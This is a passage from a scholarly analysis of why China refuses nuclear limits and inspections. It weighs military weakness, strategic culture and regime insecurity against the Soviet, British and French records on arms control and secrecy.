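The studies do not show that today's leaders think as Ming officials did. Johnston sees elements of several strategic cultures in modern China. One is hyper-militarist and draws on Maoist ideas of struggle and a Leninist fear of ideological contamination. Another is ordinary realpolitik, which allows for some shared interests. A third is liberal and relies on trade and international institutions to contain conflict. We need more recent evidence, such as Li Bin's account of Chinese nuclear thinking, to judge which of these prevails among the people who control nuclear weapons.

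### Why a realpolitik culture looks like weakness

If China's leaders hold parabellum beliefs, then while China was weaker they would hide its forces, build them up and refuse any treaty that froze its inferiority. A weak state without such a culture would do the same, for the reasons in Coe and Vaynman's model. China's refusals so far are therefore poor evidence for either explanation over the other.

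Weakness and strategic culture predict different Chinese behavior only once China is strong. China could then no longer cite weakness as a reason to refuse limits and inspections, but a parabellum leader would still see an American gain in security as a Chinese loss. Such a leader would use the new strength to press for further gains and accept only limits that constrain the United States more than China.

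An assertive China would not prove that culture was the cause, though. In a blog post that Columbia University Press excerpted in *Yuan-kang Wang Challenges The Myth of Chinese Exceptionalism*, Wang predicts that China will try to expand its sphere of influence in East Asia if its power keeps growing. As a structural realist, he explains foreign policy by the distribution of power, so his prediction does not depend on Chinese beliefs. Johnston and Wang expect similar behaviour but disagree about its cause. If Johnston is right, Chinese leaders learned their realpolitik, and their successors could unlearn it even if the balance of power stayed the same. Gray thinks something like this happened in Moscow in the late 1980s, when Soviet policy changed radically without a matching change in American military strength.

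Culture may also explain behaviour that weakness does not. Ford (2016) finds that realpolitik predominates in Chinese behaviour, but that Chinese strategic culture makes Beijing more sensitive to image, reputation and rank than a classic realist would expect. Ford thinks this can make China less flexible and more willing to use force. Sensitivity to rank could also affect arms control. China might reject a treaty that allowed the United States 1,500 warheads and China 800, even if it could still retaliate, because the treaty would put its lower rank in writing. If China rejected unequal limits that left it secure but accepted equal ones, that would suggest concern about status.

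### How regime insecurity would work

Leaders can fear losing power whatever their traditions, so regime insecurity is a different explanation from strategic culture. If the Communist Party fell, a culture of concealment would persist, but secrecy that served only to protect the party would lose its purpose.

*A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy, with Xi Jinping’s Politics in Command* (Stevens, 2025) explains Chinese policy through the scholar Steve Tsang's idea of "party-state realism", in which the party, under Xi, leads everything and puts its own interests first when deciding what is good for China. That priority could affect nuclear policy.

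Secrecy helps the party rule, because citizens find it harder to criticise the government or organise against it when they do not know what it spends or how often it fails. Since the party already withholds this kind of information, it needs no special reason to hide its warhead count. If it published the figure, Chinese citizens could ask why the arsenal had grown and what it cost, as members of the US Congress do about American weapons.

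The party also fears foreign subversion. Since the 1950s Chinese leaders have warned of "peaceful evolution", a supposed Western plan to end communist rule through ideas and contacts instead of war. Nuclear inspections would give foreigners a legal right to visit bases and meet officers whose loyalty the party depends on. Beijing can cite the CIA's infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq as a precedent.

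Concentrated decision-making makes even harmless cooperation difficult. If only a few top leaders may speak for China in a crisis, an officer who answers a hotline risks saying something without permission and can avoid that risk by not answering. This could explain some of China's reluctance about hotlines.

Suppressing dissent can keep a mistaken policy in place. A Chinese specialist who thinks that some openness would make China safer has little to gain by saying so, and advisers may tell leaders what they expect to hear about American intentions. Tong Zhao describes such pressures in his work on politics under Xi. American restraint would have less effect on leaders who heard only hostile motives offered for it.

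These are plausible reasons for secrecy, but they do not show how much regime insecurity matters in practice. The party has tolerated hundreds of chemical weapons inspections, so its fear of foreigners does not rule out every kind of access. Insecure rulers may also want arms control, because it can save money and calm a dangerous rival while they deal with trouble at home. The theory can become circular if an analyst infers from China's secrecy that its rulers are afraid, then uses their fear to explain the secrecy. Purges, protests and spending on domestic security would give separate evidence of how threatened the party feels.

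### Domestic change as an opening for agreements

Jane Vaynman helped develop the model of why arms control is rare. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues that agreements become more likely when a rival's domestic politics are volatile, meaning that a new leader, a cabinet change or public unrest could change its foreign policy.

Political change can lead to an agreement by making a state less sure what to believe about its rival. If Washington is 90 per cent certain that a rival would cheat, it will not sign anything. A change of leadership might reduce that to 50 per cent, even if nobody knows whether the new leader is better or worse. An agreement then becomes worth trying, but only with intrusive monitoring. Vaynman calls this pathway "risking". In the "hedging" pathway, two states already trust each other enough to show restraint informally. When a political change makes them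 less sure, they write the arrangement down and add light monitoring, such as exchanges of reports.

Both pathways appear in an example with invented values. Suppose informal restraint is worth 12 to a state if its rival complies and −40 if the rival cheats. An agreement with light monitoring is worth 10 or −15 in the same two cases, and one with intrusive inspections is worth 6 or −3. Having no agreement is worth zero. Inspections limit the damage from cheating, but they cost money and reveal the state's own secrets. The table gives the average value of each choice.

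| Chance that the rival cheats | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intrusive inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.4 | 8.8 | 5.6 | Informal restraint |
| 20% | 1.6 | 5.0 | 4.2 | Light monitoring |
| 50% | −14.0 | −2.5 | 1.5 | Intrusive inspections |
| 90% | −34.8 | −12.5 | −2.1 | No agreement |

Hedging is the move from 5 to 20 per cent, and risking is the move from 90 to 50.

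The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty followed the second pathway. In September 1987 Ronald Reagan met his advisers to decide how much verification to demand, and they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to limit arms. Soviet leaders also had doubts about Reagan, who had called their country an "evil empire" but was now weakened by scandal and an election defeat. The two sides signed the treaty three months later.

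Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, from which the book grew, also provides statistical evidence from data on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Both leadership change and public unrest made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes. The book's other case studies are India and Pakistan, Egypt and Israel, and the Iran nuclear deal, so applying its argument to China is an inference.

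Xi has led China since 2012, and American officials have settled views of what to expect from Beijing. On Vaynman's theory, a succession in China could create an opportunity for talks even if the new leader were no reformer. Political change in Washington could have the same effect on Beijing. In a comment for the publisher of Vaynman (2026), Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, reads the book as advice to all three large nuclear powers and urges them to look for openings in times of rapid change and mistrust.

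Volatility creates an opportunity for an agreement, but regime insecurity could remove it. An agreement would require intrusive monitoring, and a new Chinese leader who was not yet secure might be especially afraid to let foreign inspectors in. Beijing might therefore be least able to accept the terms just when Washington became willing to sign.

### Whether the wish for arms control is itself a cultural error

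Some American critics think negotiators make a more basic mistake by assuming that rivals share American goals. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, calls this assumption "culturally egotistical". Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States wants stability because it benefits from the existing world order, while China and Russia are building up their militaries to replace that order and so have no reason to accept meaningful limits. Trachtenberg cites the 1972 treaty restricting missile defences. American officials thought Moscow had accepted mutual vulnerability, but the greatest Soviet build-up of large missiles suited to attacking American forces came afterwards. Trachtenberg does not object to talks with rivals but thinks the United States should not expect them to produce agreements.

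The warning about projection is sound, and Snyder made a similar one in 1977. The conclusion is less certain, because rivals can benefit from an agreement even if their goals differ. The Carnegie Endowment (2020), a Washington think tank, argued that arms control could reduce the most dangerous parts of the US–China confrontation without ending it, and that neither government had seriously explored this. The Quincy Institute also argued in January 2026 that the nuclear superpowers still had good reason to cooperate.

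Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. They include treaties that winners imposed on losers, such as Versailles, so the total overstates how often rivals agree freely. But the 1987 treaty shows that two governments can accept intrusive inspections while each doubts the other's intentions. Vaynman leaves open whether arms control makes states safer, so the book is a stronger reply to Trachtenberg's claim that agreement is impossible than to the claim that agreement would not help the United States.

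Trachtenberg also infers China's goals largely from its military build-up and assertive behaviour. But a China that feared for its ability to retaliate would also build more weapons. Chinese specialists who ask Washington to acknowledge mutual vulnerability are asking for something close to what American negotiators thought Moscow had accepted in 1972.

Johnston thinks the United States and China are especially prone to "maximum difference imaging", which means assuming that a rival is as different from oneself as possible. This is the opposite error to projection. Americans tend to stereotype the Chinese as masters of deception and long-term planning, while a common Chinese stereotype makes Americans hegemonists and the Chinese inherently peaceful. These beliefs matter even where they are wrong. Mahnken notes in *Secrecy and stratagem* that Chinese thinkers see strategic culture as an important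 influence on their own behaviour and that of others, and that the People's Liberation Army has published a book on the subject. If each side thinks the other acts from a fixed character, neither has much reason to offer concessions.

### What evidence could separate the explanations

China's secrecy cannot show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict it. Suppose weakness would make a state secretive 95 per cent of the time and regime insecurity would do so 90 per cent of the time. Observing secrecy would then multiply the odds of weakness over regime insecurity by only 1.06.

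The kind of information China withholds is more revealing. Military weakness gives Beijing a reason to hide the present location of a missile brigade, which an attacker could use. But an attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of warheads China had in 1985, so a refusal to publish that number would point to habit or party control. A party that guards information in order to rule might also hide basic facts from China's own diplomats, which concealment aimed at a foreign enemy would not require.

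The power-asymmetry explanation would be less convincing if a confident China stayed closed, or if China opened up while its forces were still vulnerable. Evidence that Chinese leaders ignored the beliefs scholars attribute to them when making decisions would weaken the strategic culture explanation. So would evidence that countries with quite different traditions behaved the same way when they were weak, which makes other small nuclear powers a useful comparison. Johnston adds that a culture can exist and still fail to explain behaviour, because bureaucratic routines, a leader's personality or an adversary's actions can override it.

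Regime insecurity would be a weaker explanation if China admitted nuclear inspectors during a purge or a wave of protests, or kept refusing them under a government that did not fear being overthrown. If China's refusals did not vary with the regime's insecurity, that insecurity might still help explain why China began with secrecy, but not the timing of later policy changes.

A change of leader in Beijing with no change in the military balance would be an especially useful test of these explanations. The power-asymmetry explanation predicts little change in policy, and so does the strategic-culture explanation if the new leader shares the old beliefs. If China suddenly became willing to accept inspections, that would suggest domestic politics had been the obstacle.

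## The Soviet Union before and after nuclear parity

Two changes in the Soviet Union help separate the explanations for China's behaviour. Around 1970 the country caught up with the United States in numbers of long-range missiles, while the same party stayed in power. In 1985 it got a leader with very different ideas, at a time when neither side's missile totals were changing much. If weakness had been the main cause of Soviet secrecy, catching up should have reduced it a good deal, but most of the secrecy lasted until after the change of leader.

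### What Moscow accepted as it caught up

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority to control and inspect all dangerous atomic work, and offered to give up the American bombs once the system was running. Moscow, three years away from its first test, wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which each side's reconnaissance aircraft could fly over the other's territory, and Moscow rejected that too. A weak state had reason to refuse both ideas, because inspectors would have learned how far behind its programme was and aircraft would have found targets for American bombers.

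By 1960 secrecy was hiding how few missiles the Soviet Union had. American intelligence expected it to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles in 1961 and 350 to 450 by 1963, according to Wu's *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, a history meant to help China prepare for its own arms control talks. In September 1961, the Americans concluded from satellite photographs that Moscow had deployed between 10 and 25.

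This secrecy also did the Soviet Union some harm. In the 1960s it built an air defence system near Leningrad, which the West called Tallinn, and American analysts could not tell whether it might also stop missiles. The United States began developing missiles with several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs), and assigned more than 100 extra warheads to Tallinn and the missile defences around Moscow. Tallinn turned out to be only an air defence system. By then, as Wu points out, a nuclear war would have done Moscow far more damage than if it had built no defences.

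The Soviet Union accepted a limit on its nuclear testing in 1963, well before parity. In 1958, a conference of experts had concluded that a network of ground stations, ships and aircraft could detect most underground tests above five kilotons, but that inspectors would have to visit the site of any event that might have been a test. Moscow and Washington then argued about how many visits to allow and whether the host could veto them. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three a year, but Washington wanted more. The 1963 treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where the ban did not require inspectors.

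That treaty may have helped preserve the American lead. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) notes that Robert McNamara told the Senate the treaty could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground. But the treaty also made it harder for West Germany to build a bomb, which Moscow badly wanted to prevent. The Soviet Union therefore accepted a limit while it was weak, when the limit served another purpose and required no inspections.

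| Year | Missile balance | What Moscow accepted | What Moscow refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | No intercontinental missiles; only the United States has atomic bombs | Nothing | The Baruch Plan's international control and inspection |
| 1955 | No intercontinental missiles; United States ahead in bombers | Nothing | Open Skies |
| 1961 | 10 to 25 Soviet intercontinental missiles; United States ahead | Nothing new | The inspections Washington wanted for a full test ban |
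| 1963 | United States still well ahead | A partial test ban without inspections | The same inspections |
| 1972 | Ceilings of 2,347 Soviet and 1,710 American missiles on land and at sea | Caps on missiles and missile defences, checked by satellite | Supplying figures on its own forces; on-site inspection |
| 1979 | Equal ceilings on missiles and bombers combined | Exchange of basic data; some limits on encrypting missile-test signals | On-site inspection of missile forces |
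| 1987 | Rough equality in long-range forces; United States ahead in technology | Destruction of intermediate-range missiles, with on-site inspection | Inspection at any time and place, which Washington also came to oppose |
| 1991 | Equal ceilings of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 counted warheads | Deep cuts in its heaviest missiles, with inspections | A ban on mobile intercontinental missiles |

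The first caps on long-range missiles came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. By then the Soviet Union was adding about 200 missiles a year, while the United States had no plans to add any. The 1972 agreements, known as SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The accompanying Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites, later reduced to one. The United States accepted a lower missile ceiling than the Soviet Union partly because it expected to stay ahead in warheads.

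In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed at Vladivostok on equal ceilings of 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. These ceilings demanded little of either side. Jimmy Carter's campaign thought the two sides had simply stapled their defence plans together, according to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Interview with David Aaron, 1986*. Parity made Moscow willing to limit its forces, but at first only to roughly what it already planned to build.

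### How secrecy outlasted parity

During SALT I the Soviet delegation refused to give the Americans any information about its nuclear forces. The two sides negotiated from American figures and used American names for Soviet weapons. Once, the American general Royal Allison brought out a map of Soviet intercontinental missile sites. According to Wu, General Nikolai Ogarkov took Allison aside and asked him not to do it again, because the civilians in the Soviet delegation were not authorised to see such information.

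Other evidence supports this often-retold story. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, told a 1994 conference that Soviet diplomats knew about nuclear war only what they had learned from American sources. According to the transcript by Savranskaya and Welch (1994), *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, he added that the Soviet side never volunteered a figure for its own weapons, but waited for an American number and then said yes or no. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* from the end of SALT I records one such exchange, in which Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, offered Dobrynin different ways of counting Soviet submarines and explained that the Soviet Union would end up with 62 submarines carrying 950 missiles.

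Military weakness cannot explain Ogarkov's request, because the Americans already had the map and he was only keeping it from Soviet officials. Armies everywhere restrict information to reduce leaks, which may account for some of this. But hiding the missiles from the diplomats who were negotiating about them also let the General Staff control what the Foreign Ministry could propose. Habit or a struggle for control inside the state explains the incident much better than fear of an American attack does.

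The Soviet Union was a little more open in the next round. Under American pressure, it supplied a simple set of data on its forces for the SALT II treaty of 1979, so Dobrynin's "never" was a slight exaggeration. The two sides also argued about telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends back during a test, which can reveal its size and performance. Moscow promised not to encrypt any signals that the treaty covered. The American military representative complains in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that this was a "Catch 22", because the Soviet side then refused to write the information the Americans wanted into the treaty.

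Moscow was willing to accept some foreign observers. In 1976 it signed a treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those used in large construction projects, that let foreigners bring instruments to some of the biggest blasts. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990. Like chemical weapons inspections in China, these visits would have revealed nothing about missile locations.

The Americans also sometimes asked for inspections because they wanted Moscow to refuse. Kissinger wanted to turn down a ban on multiple warheads without taking the blame at home, and according to Wu, he attached on-site inspection to the proposal because he knew Moscow would reject it. A member of the American delegation told the broadcaster WGBH that senior Soviet officials later said their government would have accepted a ban on testing multiple warheads. The officials' recollection is not proof, but it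 suggests that Moscow was somewhat more willing to accept limits than a list of its refusals implies.

Soviet policy on inspections changed quickly under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. In September 1986 the Soviet Union agreed at a conference in Stockholm to let foreign inspectors check military exercises on its territory at short notice. In December 1987 it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let inspectors verify the initial data, watch the destruction of missiles and visit sites at short notice. In 1988 each superpower let the other measure a nuclear test at its own test site. Soviet negotiators soon offered their own ideas. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the later talks on long-range weapons refers to Soviet proposals for verifying mobile missiles.

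Inspectors therefore arrived about 15 years after the Soviet Union reached numerical parity. A defender of the power-asymmetry explanation could reply that parity in numbers did not give Moscow a secure second strike. There is evidence for this. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, reports that in 1980 about 75 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads were on land-based intercontinental missiles, mostly in silos, while half of America's were on submarines. By 1979 only about 300 Soviet intercontinental missiles would have survived an American first strike, although American estimates suggested that 650 might. In the late 1970s Soviet leaders feared they were falling back into inferiority.

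Even so, 300 missiles, many with several warheads, could have done far more damage than McNamara's standard required. The reply also does not explain the timing. In 1987 the United States was deploying more accurate missiles and researching space-based missile defences. Moscow opened its missile bases while the threat to its ability to retaliate was growing, which is the reverse of what the power-asymmetry explanation predicts.

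### Whether Soviet doctrine became more American

In the 1960s the American and Soviet governments had opposite views on missile defence. American officials argued that defences would provoke an arms race. Nazarkin (2021) sums up the Soviet view as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral". In June 1967 Moscow turned down an American offer to negotiate limits on missile defences, but five years later it signed the ABM Treaty.

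Nazarkin credits American arguments, which eventually reached Soviet leaders. *Negotiating Primacy* adds a technical reason. By October 1967 a Soviet scientific committee had concluded that the country's planned national missile defence would not work, which gave the Soviet government an obvious interest in stopping the United States from building one. But that interest alone may not explain how firmly the idea of limiting defences took hold. Sokov (2019) writes in *US-Soviet Arms Control During Détente* that Moscow never again departed from the view that limits on offensive weapons depend on limits on defences.

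Americans disagreed far more about whether Soviet leaders accepted mutual vulnerability. In 1976 the director of the CIA, George H. W. Bush, appointed a group of outside experts, known as Team B and led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, to reassess Soviet intentions. Team B concluded that Moscow wanted to be able to win a nuclear war, not just deter one. Pipes argued that Soviet strategists rejected the idea of mutual suicide and believed the better-prepared country could survive as a functioning society. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes, 1986* (1986), Pipes linked this view to a Soviet strategy of seeking global hegemony by every available means.

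Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat who had served in the American SALT delegation, disagreed. He argued from Soviet military writings that the leadership had accepted mutual deterrence by the end of the 1960s. Soviet officers still planned to fight and prevail if a war began, but Garthoff thought this was their job and did not show that their government believed it could win. The dispute was about how much anyone can infer about political leaders from war plans and weapons. Analysts face the same difficulty when they try to infer China's intentions from its missile silos.

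After the Cold War, John Hines led a study for the Pentagon contractor BDM based on interviews with former Soviet officers, analysts and weapons designers. The study compared their answers with what Americans had believed during the Cold War. The comparison also became his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995). Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the BDM study and summarised its findings in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

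The interviews contradict Pipes on the most important point. A Soviet Defence Ministry study in 1968 found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. None of the Soviet leaders believed the official ideology that the country could survive one. In a 1972 exercise, briefers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million people and destroy 85 per cent of Soviet industry. A general who was there recalled that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, trembled when asked to press a button and wanted to be sure it was only an exercise.

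But the interviews do not fully support Garthoff's side either. The officials said they had sought superiority in intercontinental missiles because they thought the United States was trying to stay ahead and that they would fall dangerously behind unless they overtook it. Until Brezhnev renounced the option in 1980, they were prepared to strike first if they saw the United States preparing to attack. They doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited for long, as Snyder had suspected in 1977. Almost all of them had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike, partly because American silos stood close together with fairly weak protection and so looked useless for anything except attacking first.

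The study also attributes the Soviet build-up of the 1970s to weapons factories, which had so much influence under Brezhnev that they delivered more missiles than the armed forces had asked for. When some officials suggested cuts, managers objected that workers would lose their jobs. Critics of arms control have instead treated the build-up as proof that Moscow never accepted mutual vulnerability.

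People who lost the Cold War had reasons to present themselves as defensive and to blame the arms industry. Burr and Savranskaya acknowledge the problems of memory, and Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not convinced that the industry had mattered so much. The admissions about superiority and pre-emption are more credible because they reflected badly on the speakers. Former American officials also told BDM that Soviet leaders had believed in deterrence and had not thought a nuclear war could be won.

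Soviet leaders had therefore accepted mutual vulnerability as a fact, but they still did not feel safe or adopt the American theory of stability. Sokov argues that from 1969 the two countries negotiated without a common theory and shared only vague general ideas. Geography was one obstacle. In American theory, submarines were the most stabilising weapons, but the Soviet navy had poor access to the open ocean, so Moscow relied on the large land-based missiles that Washington considered most dangerous.

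### Why Moscow agreed to limits and then to inspections

Satellites made the 1972 limits possible, as Coe and Vaynman's model predicts. But satellites arrived in the same decade as parity, so the Soviet record cannot show how much each contributed to the limits. Satellites also do not explain why Moscow accepted inspectors in the 1980s, when the United States had already been counting Soviet silos by satellite for two decades.

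Status was another motive. Sokov writes that Soviet leaders saw détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s, as their main rival's formal recognition that they led a superpower. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, a Soviet military expert on SALT describes parity as an achievement of all the Soviet peoples. Limits with equal ceilings formally recorded that parity. Inspections did not confer similar status, which may be one reason they came later.

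Sokov also thinks the timing depended on an unusual match between the two countries. The United States was pulling back after Vietnam, and the Soviet Union wanted to consolidate its gains. When both trends reversed, détente collapsed, but arms control talks survived because their aim was narrower. On this view, Moscow negotiated because it thought it was doing well and wanted to protect its position. A rising power that expects to gain more by waiting would have less reason to settle.

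Cameron puts more weight on the superpowers' shared fears about other countries. By the 1960s both worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany, the spread of bombs to countries such as India, and restless allies. The 1963 test ban, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT I all helped them keep their joint dominance. Parity cannot explain why Moscow accepted the test ban while it was still weak, but this shared interest can. It also makes the Soviet case less reliable as a guide to China, because Beijing has no comparable joint dominance to defend, and Cameron notes that China's strength rests far more on its economy and conventional forces than on nuclear weapons.

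Economic strain also made an agreement more attractive to Moscow. In *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg discusses evidence that Moscow had capped the growth of military spending before Gorbachev took power. But the leaders who did so still kept inspectors out, and it took a change of leader to make this agreement acceptable.

Gorbachev judged the military balance differently from his predecessors. In May 1987 he told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, that parity was already a reliable guarantee against attack, because any attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation. Soviet generals had looked at much the same forces and worried about how many silos would survive. Gorbachev also said that if the country kept matching the United States rifle for rifle, it could forget about building socialism. He hoped that large concessions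 would persuade Washington to make some of its own, and by 1991 he needed Western financial help.

Gorbachev did not act entirely alone. *Negotiating Primacy* describes support in the Foreign Ministry, where experts considered the large silo-based missiles vulnerable and wanted to move to mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. Still, his arrival is the closest the Soviet record comes to the test that a succession in Beijing might provide. Soviet policy on inspections changed soon after he took power, without an improvement in the military balance. This supports Vaynman's argument about political change and counts against the idea that a Leninist party cannot admit foreign inspectors. However, Gorbachev was also loosening the party's control over information at home, and may have feared inspectors less than a more cautious leader would.

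### How Washington used stability to seek an advantage

The Western practice that Moscow was supposed to be joining did not always follow Western theory. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) separates three aims governments pursue in arms talks: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. Officials can support the same treaty for different reasons, and Maurer's main example is the ABM Treaty.

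The State Department wanted to limit missile defences because it thought they were destabilising. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would eventually produce much better defences than Soviet industry could. They accepted tight limits only after the Senate almost refused to fund the American system in 1969, because a treaty would hold Moscow to the same low level. When Congress later seemed more willing to pay, they asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. Nixon settled for equal numbers, but the treaty left research unrestricted and let either side withdraw if its supreme interests required it, as the United States did in 2002.

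Washington also pressed ahead with multiple warheads and more accurate missiles, which SALT I did not restrict, although this was destabilising by Schelling's standards. Cameron cites the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green, who found that some American officials thought these weapons could limit damage in a nuclear war. Officials also valued them for showing allies that the United States was still ahead.

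The meaning of stability changed under Ronald Reagan. In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin had called for restraint by both sides. Reagan's officials applied the idea mainly to Soviet weapons. They called the large Soviet silo-based missiles destabilising, and new American submarine missiles and bombers stabilising because these were harder to destroy. They even presented a planned space-based missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative, as a route to a better kind of stability. A Soviet general complained that the Americans had "discovered a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles".

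When negotiations resumed in March 1985, Moscow was closer than Washington to the original American theory. It wanted limits on missile defences and on accurate new weapons, to preserve mutual vulnerability. This position also best protected Soviet forces, so it is weak evidence that Soviet beliefs had changed. China's demand that Washington acknowledge mutual vulnerability could also reflect either belief in the theory or self-interest.

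The 1991 START I treaty mostly followed the American position. *Negotiating Primacy* compares the two sides' opening demands with the result on five issues. The United States won on three and gained more from a compromise on a fourth.

- The treaty placed no new limits on missile defences, which Moscow had originally made a condition of any deal.
- Moscow halved its heaviest missiles, from 308 to 154, and accepted a ban on new types.
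- The treaty counted each of the first 150 American bombers with cruise missiles as carrying ten, although a B-52 could carry 20. The United States could therefore deploy about 3,000 of these missiles and count only 1,500.
- Each side declared its nuclear cruise missiles at sea separately, with a high ceiling and no verification.

The fifth issue was mobile intercontinental missiles, which Moscow kept the right to deploy. American officials had publicly opposed them as hard to verify, but admitted in private that the United States could not target them effectively. The treaty confined the missiles to bases of five square kilometres and required notice before they dispersed. These rules made the missiles easier to count but also easier to find, a trade-off between monitoring and security that weaker powers fear. According to an internal Soviet analysis, the treaty's rules for counting warheads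 would let the United States deploy more than 8,300 and the Soviet Union about 7,400, although the official limit for each was 6,000.

Many scholars still regard START I as a high point of cooperation, and *Negotiating Primacy* does not show that it made the Soviet Union less safe. Thousands of Soviet warheads remained, and a force with fewer vulnerable silo-based missiles may have been more stable for both sides. The American documents are stronger evidence about motives, and they suggest that Chinese officials who see arms control as a way to constrain a rival are right about part of the Soviet experience. They also make convergence harder to define, since Washington was changing its own idea of stability while urging Moscow to accept that idea.

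### Limits, transparency and concepts compared

Parity mattered most for limits on weapons. Moscow did not cap its long-range missiles until it had caught up in numbers. In *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899*, a study of Russian and Soviet policy up to 1987, Morriss (1990) concludes that agreements required military parity, and that a weaker Soviet Union would negotiate while it kept building. The 1963 test ban, signed while Moscow was still behind, shows that parity was not necessary for every kind of agreement. The claim holds better for caps on the main forces, because an early cap would have locked in Soviet inferiority.

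The Soviet Union was slower to accept transparency than limits. After numerical parity, it agreed to share a short list of data only after seven more years of talks, and it allowed no inspectors at its missile bases until Gorbachev. If China behaved the same way, then once it felt secure it might soon accept a cap that satellites could check, but continue to refuse inspections for a long time. This pattern is consistent with secrecy that began because of weakness and then became a habit of the armed forces and the party.

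Soviet thinking about nuclear stability changed before Soviet transparency did, and only in part. While their forces were still catching up, Soviet leaders recognised that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and they came to oppose missile defences at about the time they reached parity. But they continued to disagree with Washington about which weapons were dangerous. We can therefore infer little about whether a government will open its bases from its agreement with the broad idea of stability.

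The Soviet case is enough to disprove the claim that parity alone soon makes a nuclear power transparent, but one case cannot show how long China would take to follow, or whether it ever would. Parity, satellites and fear of nuclear proliferation all pushed Moscow towards arms limits within about ten years, and a new leader and a failing economy later pushed it towards inspections. The Soviet Union was also a one-party state with a long tradition of official secrecy, so its record cannot show how much of its behaviour any weak nuclear power would have shared. Smaller nuclear powers with elected governments are a better test.

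## Britain, France and India as smaller nuclear powers

During the Cold War, Britain and France each had a few hundred warheads against the Soviet Union's tens of thousands. Both were democracies with a free press, and neither shared China's traditions. If weakness alone makes a nuclear power refuse limits and hide its weapons, both should have behaved as China does. Both refused limits, but they published figures for their arsenals after the Cold War.

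### Why three unlike countries chose similar strategies

In *Deterrence and Security in the 21st Century*, Goldstein (2000) compared the nuclear policies of China, Britain and France, drawing partly on declassified documents. In the 1950s China was a poor revolutionary state allied with Moscow, while Britain and France were much richer democracies allied with Washington. But each faced an enemy it could not match and doubted that its ally would risk destruction to protect it, and each built a small nuclear force of its own. When countries this different make the same choice, a shared cause is more likely than three separate ones, and these three had a similar position in the balance of power. Political scientists call an explanation based on that position structural.

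Standard deterrence theory requires weapons that are certain to survive an attack and a threat that leaders could rationally carry out, and the smaller powers often had neither. A British prime minister who fired on Moscow would have invited the destruction of what remained of Britain. Goldstein argues that weak states can deter anyway, and that the standard theory may reflect the superpowers' experience or aspirations more than the logic of deterrence. If so, China's reliance on first-strike uncertainty was an ordinary strategy for a weak nuclear power.

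*Minimum Nuclear Deterrence Research* (Giles, Cleary and Ledgerwood, 2003), a study for the US Defense Department, reached similar conclusions about the size of the British, French and Indian forces. None of the three could spend more on nuclear weapons without badly hurting its economy or its conventional forces. Hydrogen bombs let each threaten enormous damage with few weapons, and each decided that beyond a certain point more weapons added nothing.

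France, Britain and China differed on how much damage they had to threaten to deter an enemy. French planners wanted to be able to kill as many Soviet citizens as France had people, about 45 million in the 1960s. Britain wanted to be sure of destroying Moscow. China, which had at most 24 intercontinental missiles in 2003, thought putting a few American cities at risk was enough. Weakness explains why all three forces were small, but national beliefs about what would deter an enemy also affected their size.

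All three also reacted to missile defence in much the same way. After the Soviet Union built interceptors around Moscow, Britain made very expensive upgrades to its submarine missiles, and France put several warheads on each of its own. China's response to American defences can therefore be explained without appealing to culture.

Giles and colleagues are less consistent about secrecy. They attribute China's ambiguity to ancient military tradition. Yet they expect states such as North Korea to hide their weapons, at least until they have many, because these states are weaker than the United States. If weakness is enough to explain North Korea's secrecy, it could also explain China's.

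Goldstein's comparison covers only countries that built nuclear weapons, and it explains their deterrent strategies better than their attitudes to arms control. Countries in similar positions may also behave only roughly alike. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre (2025) expects China to keep behaving differently from Russia even as their arsenals become more alike, because their histories, political structures and military organisations differ.

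### British and French terms for arms control

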